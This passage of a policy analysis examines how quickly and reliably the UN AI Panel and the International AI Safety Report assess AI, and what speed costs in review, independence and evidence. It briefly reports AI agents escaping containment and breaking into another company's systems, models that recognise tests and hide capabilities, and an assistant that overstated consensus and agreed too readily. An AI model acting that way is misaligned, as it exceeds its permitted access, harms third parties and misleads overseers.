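Many of the publication dates follow the diplomatic calendar. The UN Panel released each of its three publications within days of a major meeting, and the second edition of the Safety Report came out before the summit in India. This timing gives a report an audience, but it also fixes the deadline however much work remains. The Panel met its July deadline by publishing a less complete report and its September deadline by publishing an unedited one.

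### Have governments used these documents?

Governments want assessments more often than once a year. At the June briefing, the EU told the co-chairs that AI was changing faster than annual reports could follow, and asked what rapid assessments they planned in between. It suggested nine subjects for briefs, including cybersecurity, education, children and the labour market. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, asked what the Panel would recommend on access to technology and the divide between rich and poor countries. The November brief addresses part of that question, though there is no evidence that the Panel wrote it in response.

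There is much less evidence that governments have acted on what they received. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, joined a session on the second edition of the Safety Report at the February 2026 summit in India. Their participation shows that senior officials took an interest in the report, but not that it changed any policy.

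The timing of the first UN brief makes its influence hard to trace. Norway and Finland issued a joint appeal on the day it came out (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The appeal refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, but the two governments could have learned of the July incident from the companies' own statements, two months before the Panel published its analysis. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the appeal (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The brief may have persuaded some of the later signatories, but there is no direct evidence of this.

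The capacity-building brief's influence on the Bridgetown summit is also hard to judge. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and that participants proposed shared regional pools of computing power. Both ideas fit the brief, which includes examples of shared computing. But the brief had been public for three days at most, and developing countries had been asking for such support since long before its release. Some Panel members were due to attend the summit, so they may have had more influence in person than through the brief.

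No government appears to have publicly credited a law, budget or international commitment to any of these documents. It is too early to expect this of the two UN briefs, the older of which is less than three months old. The Safety Report's first edition has been out for almost two years, so the lack of a clear example is stronger evidence of limited influence, although officials often use background reports without citing them.

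The clearest documented use is in the UN Panel's July report. The Panel cited the second edition of the Safety Report, then five months old, as evidence on recent progress in AI capabilities, the weakness of existing governance instruments and the possible misuse of openly released models.

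## What does speed cost, and what can reduce the cost?

The UN Panel published its first brief 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure, apparently without the outside review and government approval that take the IPCC months. Critics have pointed out what a report loses without those steps.

### Less outside review

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in June 2026 that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states that sets rules for preparing and approving reports and for handling conflicts of interest. Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the UN Panel and adopted a vague resolution instead, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to work out the procedures while members were drafting the first report.

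Six months later, the Panel does not appear to have published any rules on review. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) called on the Panel to explain how members assess evidence, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views. Their institute, the AI Policy Lab (2025), had already submitted a proposal to the UN for a scientific advisory board to peer-review the Panel's work.

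The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can correct its briefs after publication. On the web page for its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel promises to post updated versions and list the earlier ones. Publishing first and correcting later gets the evidence to readers sooner, but the first version will probably get the most attention, and officials who read it in September may never see a correction.

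Four weeks of comments from outside experts before publication would have had little downside. The first brief would have moved from 21 September to 19 October, missing the General Assembly's High-Level Week but still coming out about seven months before the next annual report. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, four weeks is about a quarter of a doubling. Skipping review is easier to justify when governments must decide within days.

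### Reliance on preprints and company data

Fast reports have to use research that has not been peer reviewed and information that companies choose to release. The references in the Panel's July report include journal articles, preprints (papers posted before peer review), a Google blog post and a McKinsey article. The Panel acknowledges the problem in the UN report. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers share. A model may also have memorised the answers to a test, or may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

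Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel relies on this kind of evidence, including benchmark scores and the doubling time of AI time horizons, without explaining how it corrects for the evidence's weaknesses. The Panel took its chart of benchmark scores from the research organisation Epoch AI, and METR developed the time-horizon measure, so these are not simply companies' own claims. But the objection still holds, because readers cannot tell how much weight the Panel's members gave to a developer's own figures.

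The Panel had a better mix of sources for its first brief. It used an independent investigation by METR and disclosures from both OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose interests differed because one company's agents had broken into the other's systems.

The Safety Report's main documented check is technical feedback from its Expert Advisory Panel. Such reviewers can spot a misread or missing study, but they cannot verify company data they have not seen.

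### Less involvement by governments

Slow negotiation gives governments a stake in the result. Oweke argues that too much government involvement can damage a report's scientific credibility, but that complete isolation from governments can make the report irrelevant to them. In the negotiations over the UN Panel, developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide its administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Countries in the Global North opposed any channel for government influence.

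The IPCC's approach would have been far too slow for a brief on a recent incident. Its joint review by governments and experts lasts at least eight weeks, almost as long as the Panel took to produce its whole first brief. According to Oweke, approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Approval could be at least as hard for AI, since companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Under line-by-line approval, those two governments could weaken any sentence about them.

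Not all governments think a report's legitimacy depends on their control over it. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, the United Kingdom said trust in their independence and rigour was essential, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The Panel's second brief covered that subject nine months later, so governments can have their priorities addressed without voting on the text. The Panel also makes no policy recommendations, partly to avoid politicising its work, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

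Even without governments involved, 40 experts still have to agree, so compromise is still possible. Tucker and colleagues criticise the July report for smoothing over disagreements. They want the Panel to present competing views with the basis for each, and to use standard terms for how confident it is. Presenting competing views could also save time, because members would not have to settle disputes before publishing.

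### Conflicts of interest

The UN says Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the July report contains no declarations from individual members. The report lists the Panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

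By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company. Conflicts of interest can also involve governments. Digital Watch reports that Ukraine raised concerns about a possible conflict involving an expert Russia had nominated.

These questions matter more when a brief is about a named company. On 25 September, four days after the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, the news outlet Byline Times published an investigation by Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Ahmed alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

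An allegation of a conflict of interest can do damage even though a conflict does not show that anyone altered a finding. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a global network of science academies, warns that such allegations can undermine a report however competent its authors are. The direction of any bias is not obvious either, since a backer of OpenAI might prefer a mild account of the incident and a backer of its competitor Anthropic a harsh one.

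Tucker and colleagues compare how other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC authors make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews.

A database of their interests that members keep up to date would probably suit quick briefs best. Before drafting began, staff could look up which members had worked for, invested in or received money from the company concerned or its competitors. This check should take days rather than months. Those members could then stand aside from the drafting but still answer factual questions, so the Panel would keep their knowledge of recent systems. Even if all four members from large technology companies stood aside, 36 would remain.

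Donors are a harder problem because the Panel cannot set aside part of its funding for a single brief. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling contributions so that no donor's money pays for a particular publication.

They also want a clearer separation between the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its secretariat, because the UN technology office that coordinates the Panel also has a policy role. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the job. The Panel says the secretariat provides support on request and does not direct its scientific work.

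### More work for experts and small governments

A UN official told reporters that the Panel's members are unpaid and have to give a significant amount of their own time, according to the news site Citizen Portal. Briefs add to the hours they already spend on the annual report. Unpaid work also favours people whose employers will support it, which could make it harder to recruit independent experts from poorer institutions. Small drafting teams that change from one brief to the next would spread the work.

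Governments also have more to read. Six publications from the Safety Report and the UN Panel came out between mid-October 2025 and late November 2026. Yet most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI, according to the UN report. The Panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in major discussions on AI governance.

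For a government with few specialists, reading a reliable summary is still much less work than reading the research. Frequent publications add to the reading mainly through repetition, such as when the Safety Report covered safeguards twice in ten weeks. Each publication could open with a list of findings that have changed since the last one, so an official with little time could read only the list.

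### Evidence that arrives too late

Better procedures would not remove what the Panel calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence for important decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act.

Before a government can respond to an effect of AI, the effect has to occur, researchers have to measure it and publish their results, and an assessment body has to summarise them. Faster assessments shorten only the delay between research and report. For example, the Panel cites a US study in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect. Another country would need new research to know which result to expect, even if assessment reports came out monthly.

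Waiting does not guarantee clear evidence either. If models can recognise a test and hide what they can do, more test results may only create false confidence. The July incident provided real-world evidence, but only after the break-in had happened.

The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Most of its suggestions would require others to produce evidence sooner, through tests that are harder for models to outgrow, methods for examining models' inner workings, and monitoring after release.

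An assessment body can, however, make incomplete evidence more useful. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that different decisions need different kinds of evidence. A rough estimate may be enough to decide which safeguards to strengthen first, while setting a limit on acceptable risk may require a cautious upper estimate. If a report gave the worst plausible outcome alongside the best-supported finding, governments could take precautions before the evidence was settled.

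### An assessment written with AI

Assessment bodies could also save time in their own work. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, tested this with 13 climate scientists and an assistant based on Google's Gemini model. The scientists wrote about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that helps regulate the climate. Researchers disagree about how stable it is. The group had extensive experience leading IPCC and similar reports, but only a minority had published on this topic.

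The experiment ran for five weeks in November and December 2025. The assistant drafted an outline, the scientists revised it, and the assistant expanded it into a 3,475-word report using a collection of about 1,660 papers that the team had already gathered. Groups of scientists then reworked the sections, more than doubling the length and raising the number of references from 26 to 79. The assistant merged the sections, and four scientists made the final edits. The finished report had 7,918 words and 67 references, after 104 versions.

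The system logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work, or about three and a half hours per scientist. Participants estimated that a similar report would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies that the assistant made them two to four times faster. Four of the 13 scientists estimated that they worked more than ten times faster, which would mean over 460 hours without AI, so the estimates are rough.

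Each scientist worked less than an hour a week on average, so writing time was probably not why the project took five weeks. This suggests AI could reduce the workload of unpaid experts more than it speeds up publication.

To measure how much of the AI draft survived, the researchers used Gemini to match its sentences with those in the final report, and one of them checked every pair. Of the 131 sentences in the draft, 123 (93.9%) expressed an idea that also appeared in the final report. The scientists had added most of the final report's content, since 168 of its 288 sentences (58.3%) had no counterpart in the draft.

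The 93.9% figure counts sentences as retained even if the scientists changed the AI's wording or advice. In one such sentence, the AI had recommended refining the use of statistical early warning signals. The scientists changed this to moving beyond purely statistical signals, because such signals are prone to false alarms.

The scientists also corrected serious errors that made the science look more settled than it was. The assistant had claimed "full scientific consensus" that the circulation was weakening, which they contradicted. They lowered the confidence that humans had caused the weakening from medium to low, and added missing evidence that the circulation had been more stable than previously thought. An assessment body that used such a draft uncritically could give governments false certainty.

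In a survey afterwards, eight of the 13 scientists said they had seen the assistant agree with users too readily, and none fully trusted it. Four of the 13 thought its first draft had narrowed the group's thinking, while three disagreed.

The experiment had no comparison group working without AI, and the team switched to a newer Gemini model after the outline stage. The time log was approximate and could miss work done outside the system. Google DeepMind researchers ran the study, and the participating scientists co-wrote the paper. Outside experts and governments did not review the finished report, so the study cannot show how much faster a full assessment would be. An assessment of AI would rely more on preprints and company documents, and might use an AI assistant made by a company it was assessing.

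### Letting events trigger a revision

An assessment body could also save effort by revising a finding when something important changes, instead of waiting for the next scheduled report. Incident databases could help it notice such changes. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each maintain one, and providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, according to the UN report.

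The OpenAI incident shows how this could work. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is dated 31 July, more than seven weeks before the Panel published its brief. Under a rule set in advance, a credible case outside the laboratory could have required members to immediately review their July finding on AI systems that break safety instructions.

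Monitoring data could work the same way. For example, a body could agree to review its findings on capabilities whenever the time horizon of the leading models reached four times the figure in its last report. At the current rate, this would happen about every seven months. If progress slowed, the reviews would become less frequent without anyone changing the schedule.

However, incident data are patchy. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants warned that developers may report successes more readily than failures. A database may record an incident but not which tools were involved or how much the AI contributed. The summary in the OECD entry is AI-generated, and the monitor carries a notice that its contents do not represent the organisation's official views. A trigger should therefore start a short check by experts to decide whether a new brief is needed.

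Incident reports are also better at revealing sudden failures than gradual harm. A company may notice a break-in within days, but a slow decline in hiring or in pupils' learning may never appear in an incident database. Gradual harms would still need regular reviews.
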